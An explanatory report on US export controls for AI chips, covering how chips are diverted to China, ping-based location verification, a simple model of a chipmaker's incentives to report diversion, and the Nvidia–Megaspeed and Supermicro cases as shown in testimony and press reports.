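# Can chipmakers be trusted to report diverted AI chips? Incentives, reporting duties and who receives the tracking signal

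## How AI chips leak to restricted buyers and who decides to report it

The United States restricts who may buy AI chips, the advanced processors used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, it has limited sales of the most capable chips to China on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the limits under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the general US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a BIS license to ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives the two most important classes on the control list as 3A090 and 4A090, which roughly cover the chips themselves and the computers built around them.

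Some chips reach restricted buyers despite export controls. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow, and it often begins with a lawful sale. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Few people now dispute that chips leak, but they disagree about who should notice it and who should tell BIS.

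That question has become practical because a modern AI chip can help prove roughly where it is. Someone must receive the signal, interpret it and pass it on. The chipmaker (the company that designs and sells the chip, such as Nvidia or AMD) is in many ways the best placed to do this, but it also profits from the customers it would have to report.

The rules on which chips can be sold to China have changed several times. Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* how Nvidia kept selling to China after 2022 by building weaker models, the H800 and later the H20, to stay within the limits then in force. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20 too. In August it approved H20 sales to China in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, and in December it approved sales of the far more powerful H200 for 25 percent. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in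 *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 decision eases Chinese firms' shortage of computing power in the short term without slowing China's push to build its own chips. The hardware is the same whether an H200 is exported to China under a license or diverted there from Malaysia without one, so inspecting the chip can't show whether the sale was legal.

### The path from chipmaker to cloud

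Nvidia owns no chip factories. It buys silicon wafers from TSMC and Samsung, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble, test and package the products. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that manufacturing chips outside the United States makes it much harder for American law enforcement to detect a diversion or step in.

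The finished chip can then take several routes. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server makers, which build chips into servers and sell them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. A third group buys through wholesale channels, where a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers around the world. The end customer is often a cloud company. It may be a neocloud, a newer firm whose main business is renting out AI chips, and its tenants may be in yet another country. The EAR do not yet regulate renting time on a chip over the internet in the way they regulate shipments.

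Nvidia divides its customers into direct customers, who buy from it, and indirect customers, who buy from the direct ones. In fiscal 2025, its direct customers included server makers, system integrators and distributors, while its indirect customers included cloud companies, consumer internet firms and public bodies. Nvidia says in its annual report that it estimates the revenue from each indirect customer using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, and it warns that the true figures may differ. Nvidia therefore knows a fair amount about who ends up with its products, though partly by inference.

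Nvidia does not need to know more about where its chips go in order to make money. It earns its revenue from the sale to the direct customer, and the price is the same whether the server later goes to a bank in Kuala Lumpur or to a broker who relabels it for Shenzhen. Its gross margin in fiscal 2025 was 75 percent, and diverted chips contribute to that margin as much as any others. Under the knowledge standard, a seller is liable for later diversion only if it knew, or had strong reason to know, of it.

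Nvidia's figures for Singapore show how much billing locations can differ from shipping destinations. In fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by billing location. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent, as Caro notes from the company's filings. Voronoi (2025), a publisher of data graphics, gives the same numbers. Two percent of Nvidia's $130.5 billion total revenue is about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion worth of products invoiced in Singapore went elsewhere.

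Sales billed to Singapore are not in themselves evidence of diversion. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, gave a similar account in February 2025. According to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025), Tan said that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue and that central billing was common among global companies. For example, if an American cloud company paid for an Ohio data center through a Singapore subsidiary, the chips would be billed to Singapore. Billing records are therefore nearly useless for finding chips. Shipping records are better, but they can stop at the first delivery, after which the buyer can ship the chips elsewhere.

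Nvidia has since changed how it reports revenue by location. Its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and restates earlier years to match. On this basis, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for only $4.4 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue. Most of the money billed in Singapore, at least $19 billion, must therefore have come from companies headquartered in one of those three places. The new method is a better guide to who pays Nvidia but no better a guide to where the chips run, and the company cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters.

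### How chips leak, and how many

Usually, a shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, described this pattern in Transformer's article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

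*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese government records show a second route, in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million within about six months. The buyers included the chips in much larger contracts, which they routed through uncredentialed companies. The remaining pathway Kondi describes is opaque ownership. The example is Megaspeed, a large Singapore-based importer of Nvidia hardware that is alleged, but not proven, to have diverted chips.

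These quantities are small compared with estimates of the total. One estimate that Tavenner cites puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000. The university purchases work out at about $30,000 a chip. At that price, Kondi's 50 shipments would amount to some 440 chips, or a tenth of one percent of the estimate. The comparison is rough, since prices vary by model and the periods do not match, but it suggests how much of the estimated flow is missing from open records. The estimate itself is uncertain. Feldgoise explains that indictments and press investigations have revealed over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and that researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security built statistical models on top of them. These models depend on an assumption about the share of smuggling that nobody has detected. Assuming 90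 percent instead of 50 percent makes the total five times as large.

BIS finds cases through trade and licensing data, intelligence, overseas checks on end users, industry tips and self-disclosures. In a self-disclosure, a company voluntarily reports its own possible violation, and BIS usually lowers the penalty in return. Tips and self-disclosures depend on companies' willingness to talk, while the other sources depend on BIS itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they do not expect the $450 million that the administration has requested for it in fiscal 2027 to close the gap. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

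### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification covers any method of checking that a chip is where it should be, from in-person inspection to satellite positioning. Satellite positioning works badly because the signals do not penetrate data center walls and a smuggler can fake them. Most current proposals therefore rely on ping-based verification, which times a chip's signed replies to known servers to limit how far away it can be. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), which predates the AI chip export controls, describes two schemes in which trusted network nodes measure delays to check that a web user or a website is inside a given region. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended the approach for export enforcement because delays are harder to fake than satellite positions, though much less precise.

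To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a fresh challenge. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the server records the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds comes from at most 150 × t kilometers away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometers away, so an honest measurement of a reply from there would show at least about 17 milliseconds.

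The signature matters as much as the timing, because without it a smuggler could have any cheap computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Attestation prevents this by using a key inside the chip to prove cryptographically that a message comes from that particular chip. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, since congestion or an indirect cable route can add delay, and an owner can add it on purpose. A smuggler can also use dedicated fiber to shorten the delay, which makes a chip look closer than it would over an ordinary connection, but never closer than it is. Anyone who gains control of a landmark server can falsify the timings. The method also cannot detect a diversion until someone plugs the chip in and connects it to a network.

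Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version of ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared the method with physical inspection in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar. They still see inspections as a useful supplement for following up leads and regard the limits of ping-based verification as serious.

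### From a signal to a case

Turning a chip's reply into an enforcement case takes four steps: collecting the signal, comparing it with the location that the export authorization allows, judging whether a mismatch points to diversion or has an ordinary cause, and reporting the matter to BIS. One organization could do all four, but the technology does not require it, and proposals differ on how to divide the work.

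Whoever runs the landmark servers collects the signal. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers build the network, with BIS periodically asking exporters or end users to start the pings. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The government can also collect its own signals. Reuters, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips. These trackers can follow a crate in transit, which ping-based verification cannot do, but they cover only crates that somebody already suspects.

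The comparison requires a list of where each chip belongs, and no one currently has a complete one. BIS holds license applications and export filings, which show what a company has shipped over time but not what is in a given building today. The chipmaker has its sales records and its estimates of indirect customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners. CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. It suggests BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties for this role.

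Judging what a chip's location or silence means leaves the most room for discretion. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might be running regional cloud services for a US company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to treat location as proof of who is using a chip, but a much weaker reason not to treat it as a lead. A chip licensed for Malaysia that responds from near Shanghai needs explaining whoever is using it. A chip that stops responding is harder to interpret, because it may simply have failed and been replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent a year were replaced because of hardware and memory faults. At that rate,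 about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop responding each year for innocent reasons, so a reviewer who wanted an innocent explanation for a missing chip could usually find one.

Reporting is the last step and the only one that outsiders can easily observe. If BIS receives no report, it cannot tell whether no chips were diverted, nobody checked, or someone checked and did not report the result. A case needs all four steps, so a company that controls any one of them can be able to stop it. If a chipmaker gave the government every raw timing but kept the only list of authorized locations, it would still, in effect, decide which timings pointed to diversion.

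### When reporting pays

The following model is the author's illustration, with invented numbers, of how the last step looks to a seller that cares only about money. Suppose that a diversion has happened and the seller knows it. Let M be the profit the seller loses if it puts the customer on its no-sell list, the internal list of customers it will not supply. Let R be the cost of reporting, such as lawyers' fees and staff time. Let S be the penalty if the seller is found to have knowingly stayed silent, and let q be the chance that it is found out.

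A seller that reports pays R and loses the customer, for a total of R + M. A seller that keeps quiet loses nothing unless the truth comes out, in which case it pays the penalty and loses the customer as well. The expected cost of silence is therefore q(S + M), and reporting pays if

q(S + M) > R + M, that is, if q > (R + M) / (S + M).

Take M = 100, R = 5 and S = 300, all in millions of dollars. The threshold is 105/400, so reporting pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds 26.25 percent. Smugglers design their routes to keep that chance low. At a 75 percent gross margin, a profit of $100 million corresponds to about $133 million of sales, a small fraction of the $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for fiscal 2026. If the customer is worth ten times as much and the penalty stays the same, the threshold rises to 1,005/1,300, or 77 percent, so a fixed fine gives the chipmaker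 less reason to report a larger customer.

So far the seller has known about the diversion. In practice it makes an earlier choice, which is whether to find out. It can run location checks or leave them off. It can pay for a post-shipment check, a visit by the seller or its agent to confirm that delivered equipment is still on site, or it can save the airfare. Suppose that ignorance carries no penalty and that q = 0.3. A seller whose customer is in fact diverting chips then faces these costs:

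| What the seller does | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Does not look | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Looks, then reports | 5 + 100 = 105 |
| Looks, then keeps quiet | 0.3 × (300 + 100) = 120 |

A seller that looked would report, because reporting would cost it 105 and silence an expected 120. It foresees this and so prefers not to look. Raising S, the penalty for knowing silence, does not help, because S is not part of the cost of ignorance. The result holds at any chance of exposure above zero, not only at 0.3, because qM, the expected cost of not looking, is smaller than the cost of either alternative as long as failing to look carries no penalty. Only such a penalty, F, changes the order. If F falls due when the diversion comes to light, looking and reporting becomes the cheapest course when 0.3 × (100 + F) exceeds 105, which requires F to be above 250. At a one-in-ten chance of exposure,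 no value of F would be enough by itself, because a seller that looked would keep quiet, at an expected cost of 0.1 × (300 + 100) = 40, rather than report at 105.

Actual law puts some limits on staying ignorant. BIS tells exporters to inquire when they meet a red flag, a fact about a customer or order that calls for explanation, and forbids them to "self-blind". But the model still gives a reason to be cautious about statements of belief. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* to the Senate committee, Huang wrote that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that the company "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". A company that had never checked could truthfully write the same. Huang also described a global compliance team that vets sales and looks for red flags, so his sentence need not be read as an admission of looking away.

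The model omits a good deal, some of which favors reporting. It assumes the customer is certainly guilty. If an alert points to real diversion only half the time, and a report loses the seller the customer either way, the chance of exposure at which reporting pays doubles to 52.5 percent. Reputation can favor either choice, because exposure damages a company's standing in Washington, while a name for informing on customers may put off foreign buyers. Reporting costs less when demand exceeds supply, because a chipmaker can sell the same chips to the next customer in line and M shrinks towards zero. If M is zero, reporting known diversion pays once the chance of exposure passes 1.7 percent, though reporting still costs 5 and not looking for diversion costs nothing.

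The most serious omission is that lax enforcement may bring tighter controls, which hurt the chipmaker far more than losing one customer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter after the government imposed the license requirement on the H20 (Nvidia, 2025). In the worked example, looking and reporting costs $75 million more than not looking, so a purely selfish chipmaker would do better to look if ignoring one diversion raised the chance of a loss on the H20 scale by more than about 1.7 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe for one reseller with a few hundred chips, but quite possible for a customer that buys billions of dollars' worth, although the profit at stake is also larger. Tighter rules would also fall on every chipmaker, whoever had sold the diverted chips, so each has some reason to leave the checking to the others.

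## What Nvidia knew and reported about Megaspeed and Supermicro

Two cases show how much a chipmaker learns about its customers and what it does with that knowledge. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud, acquired tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it passed some of them on to China, but no court has found that it did. In the other case, US prosecutors have charged three people connected with Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged conspiracy to divert AI technology to China.

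Much of the public evidence on Megaspeed dates from late 2026. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1, and that the transcript is 253 pages long. The next day they questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whose transcript is 183 pages long. The committees' chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, published both transcripts with lists of highlights. Both chairmen want stricter export controls and chose passages that embarrass the company, so the witnesses' words deserve more weight than the chairmen's paraphrases.

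### From customer review to criminal inquiry

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer in 2023. Teter told the committees that the review "did not find any red flags", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), a Reuters report on the transcript. Neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had worried the reviewers.

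As far as the public evidence shows, the government became suspicious first. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on November 16 that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Late that year, Commerce checked goods already delivered to Megaspeed. Teter testified that Nvidia knew about these checks, according to the highlights in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026).

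In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list also in June, but Teter's testimony contradicts that date.

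Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, says he first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when a senior Nvidia executive told him about a meeting on a Singaporean government investigation into her. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer took part in the meeting, and Teter understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, probably within days. Soon afterwards he raised the matter with Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials.

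In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts the New York Times report on the exchange. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied by telling them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules. Some officials nevertheless thought the contact breached procedure and might compromise the case. Commerce then paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which is now running a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed.

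Nvidia also tried to check Megaspeed's equipment in Malaysia but could not finish. Teter recalled that Megaspeed said the Malaysian government was inspecting the facility, so Nvidia's staff could not open crates. He wanted them to see everything, and when they could not, he said "Let's block them", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). He dates that order to October 2025.

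Megaspeed continued to import Nvidia chips into Malaysia. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The records do not show where the chips went next, so they do not establish that any were diverted to China.

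A year later, on November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive goods under US export controls. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring the company from US-made semiconductors. Commerce also listed six affiliates over suspected diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The listing reflects the government's suspicion and is not a criminal verdict.

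### The conflicting accounts

The people involved disagree on several points, some of which bear directly on what Nvidia knew when it dealt with investigators.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia block Megaspeed? | June 2025: Department of Commerce and Department of Justice; also an Nvidia spokesman | October 2025: Teter, under oath |
| Why? | Megaspeed refused Nvidia full access in Malaysia: Teter, under oath | Bad publicity around Alice Huang: Teter in a 2026 phone call, according to a person familiar with it |
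| When did Jensen Huang learn of the block? | "Right away": Teter | "Quite a bit later": Huang |
| Had Nvidia accounted for the chips? | Inventory checks found everything in place: Nvidia, November 2025 | Staff had not physically verified every chip: Teter |
| Why did Commerce step back? | Justice took the lead after the June inspection: Department of Commerce and Department of Justice | Justice asked for a pause after Teter's emails in August: The New York Times |

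Teter is the better witness on the date of the block because he gave the order himself and said under oath that he was certain about October. His words, "I'm only sure that we did it in October", leave room for an earlier step by someone else. The June date comes from the Nvidia spokesman and the departments' statement, but these sources may not be independent. The spokesman gave the date to The Wall Street Journal, and it was in print by November 10, six days before the departments' statement. Teter testified that Nvidia had not given the date to the government and suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting". If so, the departments relied on the press for a key date in a statement meant to correct press reports. A dated entry from Nvidia's compliance system would settle when the block happened.

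The date of the block affects how to interpret Teter's August emails. If Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June, its general counsel was asking about a former customer, and the company had little to gain from the inquiry ending. If the block came in October, he was asking investigators about a company that Nvidia could still supply. An October block also makes the November imports easier to explain, since goods already in the supply chain could have taken a few weeks to reach Malaysia. After a June block, someone would have had to hold the goods for five months or keep supplying Megaspeed despite the block.

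Teter's and Huang's accounts do not fully contradict each other. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said. Huang testified that he could not confirm when or why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. He had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He may have forgotten, and he said that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block. But forgetting would be strange, because he knew Megaspeed's chief executive personally and had attended a meeting about the Singaporean investigation a few months earlier. The committee also lists testimony that Huang routinely deletes his messages, so his records may not help.

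The two accounts of the paused inquiry can both be true. Justice could have taken the lead after June and asked Commerce to stop only after the emails in August. Stanciuc, describing the Times report, does not say that Nvidia asked anyone to end the investigation, and the case went to prosecutors rather than being dropped. BIS agents resisted sharing information about the ongoing investigation, telling Teter it would be "highly unusual". Even so, if some officials were right that the contact could taint the case, a chipmaker with access to an under secretary can disrupt an investigation just by asking about it.

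### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

Nvidia says it did not know of any diversion by Megaspeed. Huang told the House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted Nvidia chips. In his Senate statement, he wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, but that recent media reports had raised further questions. He added that Nvidia would continue to investigate and cooperate with any government inquiry. When the House committees asked Teter whether he knew of any such diversion, he answered, "I don't think I know that even today." He also said that no one had raised a concern about it.

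In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks of Megaspeed's inventory had turned up nothing out of place. According to the company, US officials had also answered no when it asked if it had to stop supplying Megaspeed. This counts in Nvidia's favor. If the exchange came before the block, Nvidia stopped supplying a customer that officials had said it could keep. The spokesman said that since the ban, the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, so the department knew about the remaining trade.

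Megaspeed says that it cooperated with US inspections and takes export control laws seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Its claim to have cooperated does not contradict Teter's account of the Malaysian site, because the people who could not open the crates there worked for Nvidia, not the US government. Megaspeed also gave a reason why the crates could not be opened, which Malaysian officials could confirm or deny.

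A census could clear up a good deal if the law firm has the serial number of every chip Megaspeed ever received, including those that came through server makers, and finds each one or documents what became of it. Counting only the chips Megaspeed presents would prove only that those chips exist. A census in late 2026 also cannot show where a chip was in 2025. Power and network records from the data centers could help with that, as could evidence of what each machine was doing and for whom.

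### An incomplete count

Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found it 50,000 chips short, according to Stanciuc. At $30,000 each, the missing chips would be worth about $1.5 billion. The gap matters for detection because a company cannot notice that a chip is missing if the chip was never on its list. It does not show that any of the chips went to China.

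This seems to conflict with Teter's testimony that Nvidia has visibility into the customers of its server makers. Both can be true if Nvidia knows who those customers are but doesn't reliably know how much each one receives. Its annual report supports this reading because it describes revenue from indirect customers as an estimate. A good estimate is enough for investors, but an enforcement agency needs serial numbers to account for particular chips.

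Nvidia's visits to data centers had gaps too. The company told Washington that it had visited eight operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on this. In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but didn't say how many chips it found there. Teter later testified that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. His answer is more cautious than the company's mid-November 2025 statement and probably closer to what any set of visits can establish, since a visit shows only what was in one place on one day.

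A boxed chip cannot reply to a ping, so ping-based verification would not have helped with the crates in Malaysia, and someone had to open them. To follow its products into a customer's racks, a chipmaker would therefore need both physical access and a signal from the chips, and Nvidia had neither at this site.

Teter defended the company by comparing its chips to ordinary goods. He said they have no "inherent tracking mechanism" and that nobody knows where all of Dell's laptops are, or all of Toyota's trucks, some of which ended up with ISIS fighters. The comparison overstates Nvidia's problem. The reported value of the GB300 imports works out at about $45,000 a chip, roughly the price of a pickup truck, but 17,544 chips housed in a few buildings and connected to the internet are easier to track than the same number of trucks. Nvidia has since introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence,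 to help detect smuggling.

### How Nvidia read the signs

Megaspeed's low revenue and complicated ownership structure together raised an obvious question in 2023 about whose money would pay for the chips. If Megaspeed could not pay out of revenue, its funders mattered more than usual, and the opaque structure made them harder to identify. The evidence was still thin. A young cloud company often has little revenue because it must buy chips before it can rent them out, and a complicated ownership structure is not proof of anything. Teter testified that the review found no red flags, not that it found one and resolved it.

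By May 2025, Nvidia had more reason to be suspicious. It had known for months that Commerce was checking deliveries to Megaspeed, and investigators now wanted records of everything Nvidia had sold the company, directly or indirectly. They may not have told Nvidia what they suspected, but their request is hard to reconcile with Teter's answer that no one had raised a concern about diversion, unless he meant no one inside Nvidia. That reading would fit his other answers, but it is not reassuring, because Nvidia has a global team for spotting red flags.

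The committees also asked Teter about a hypothetical loss of 50 Blackwell chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he indicated that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if the location of up to 50 of them could not be confirmed. In its later index of the transcript, the committee wrote more loosely that he did not know whether 50 missing chips would have raised flags. Neither version describes a company policy of ignoring such losses.

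His caution has some merit. Fifty chips are less than 0.3 percent of the 17,544 that Megaspeed reportedly imported in one month. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a fleet of that size would lose about 79 chips a year to ordinary faults. A seller that treated every gap as smuggling would soon have more cases than it could investigate. But a failed chip, unlike one that nobody can find, usually leaves a record such as a warranty claim or a return. A seller told that 50 chips are missing could sensibly ask for those records, since asking takes almost no effort and would identify many of the broken ones.

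Tolerating a gap of 50 chips would also help smugglers. The 50 shipments that Kondi traced through Southeast Asia averaged about $268,000 each, or about nine chips at $30,000 a chip. Five shipments of that size, about 45 chips, could disappear without exceeding the gap that might not have troubled Teter in 2025. At about $45,000 each, 50 GB300s are worth over $2 million.

The decision to block Megaspeed counts in Nvidia's favor. By Teter's account, he stopped sales without proof of diversion, after staff could not see inside some crates and the customer gave an explanation that might well have been true. That rule is much stricter than the one his answer about the 50 chips implied, and it is better because it leaves the customer to show where the chips are. If he applied it as he described, the decision is the strongest evidence in the Megaspeed case that a chipmaker will sometimes give up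 sales over an unresolved doubt. His reported remark in 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity weakens that evidence somewhat, though both reasons could have played a part.

Jensen Huang may also have had a personal reason to help Megaspeed, separate from profit. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Reuters has been unable to reach her for comment. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. When the committees asked Teter whether Jensen Huang might have wanted him to approach the government as a favor to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility".

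Huang answered that nobody at Nvidia knew of the relationship, so it could not have affected whether colleagues told him about the block. This may be true, but it also means that nobody could have asked him to stay out of the matter. Teter's testimony partly supports Huang. When Teter told him that Nvidia should cut off Megaspeed, Huang accepted it, which would be surprising if he were determined to protect the customer.

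It is unclear who at Nvidia was supposed to make such judgments. Huang testified that the general counsel had "ultimate control" of export compliance, while Teter called it a "team and companywide effort", though he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), the chairmen questioned whether Nvidia had maintained "basic export control compliance systems". Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new posts, and its board has set up a committee to oversee export controls, so there is now at least somewhere to send future warnings.

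### Who heard about the block

AsiaOne reports Teter as saying that Nvidia did not tell the US government about its decision to put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's narrower account, he said only that Nvidia did not tell the government of a listing in June 2025. Since he places the block in October, the narrower statement may only reject the June date and leave open whether Nvidia reported the October block. The difference matters for judging Nvidia, though whether the law required a report is a separate question.

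If Nvidia did stay silent, the simple model of a seller's incentives does not explain its silence well. Under that model, a seller that has already blocked the customer has taken the main loss that reporting would bring, so it should report a known diversion even if exposure is very unlikely.

Other explanations fit better. Nvidia may have thought it had nothing to report, since an unopened crate is not a known diversion. It may have thought a report unnecessary because the government was already investigating. Or lawyers may have worried that a written account of the company's suspicions would later be used as evidence of what it knew about earlier sales. The last would be troubling, because it gives a company a reason to act on its doubts quietly and write nothing down. Even a short note could have helped investigators, who already suspected Megaspeed but did not necessarily know that it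 had turned Nvidia's inspectors away from particular crates at a particular site.

The silence toward server makers had a more direct effect, because Megaspeed obtained some of its chips through them. Teter testified that Nvidia does not automatically notify server makers when it adds a company to its no-sell list, and he indicated that it may not have told them about Megaspeed. In November 2025, Megaspeed was on Nvidia's private list but not on the government's public lists, so a server maker that checked the public lists would have found nothing. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until about 13 months after the October block. This could explain how chips reached Megaspeed in November without anyone at Nvidia knowingly breaking the block, although the public evidence does not establish how those shipments happened.

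Teter accepted that Nvidia should not ship to a server maker that it knows will supply a cloud company that is diverting chips. That duty depends on what Nvidia knows, so it does little good when Nvidia suspects a customer but only the server maker can see that customer's orders. Sending the no-sell list to every server maker would solve much of this problem. It would carry some legal risk, since a blocked customer might sue, and it would make mistakes more damaging. Instructing server makers not to supply a named customer, without making any accusation, would reduce both problems.

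Nvidia's Teter told the committees that he had informed Megaspeed's lawyer of his conversations with BIS. The agents had refused to discuss the investigation, so he may have had little to pass on, but even a refusal can confirm that an inquiry is open. A firm that is supposed to report on its customers should not tell them about its contacts with investigators, however innocent its reasons.

Chinese companies seeking to buy H200 chips under license had asked Nvidia to use two other Chinese firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as intermediaries. When the committees raised reports that these firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter, a lawyer for Nvidia, questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It can matter a great deal, because a license may allow one Chinese company to have a chip but not another, such as a military supplier.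 A chip that passes between them has been diverted without leaving China, and a company that cares only about chips crossing borders would have no reason to report it.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The Supermicro case is further along. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people tied to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US AI technology, including Nvidia chips, to China. AsiaOne reports that one of them pleaded guilty in October, which does not settle the cases against the other two. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

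The sum is more than three times the value of the GB300 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported in November 2025, and nearly 190 times the total value of the 50 shipments that Kondi traced. It also covers servers and other technology, so it cannot be reliably converted into a number of chips. The government says that such cases are not rare. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count seventeen defendants charged with semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration, in six separate investigations.

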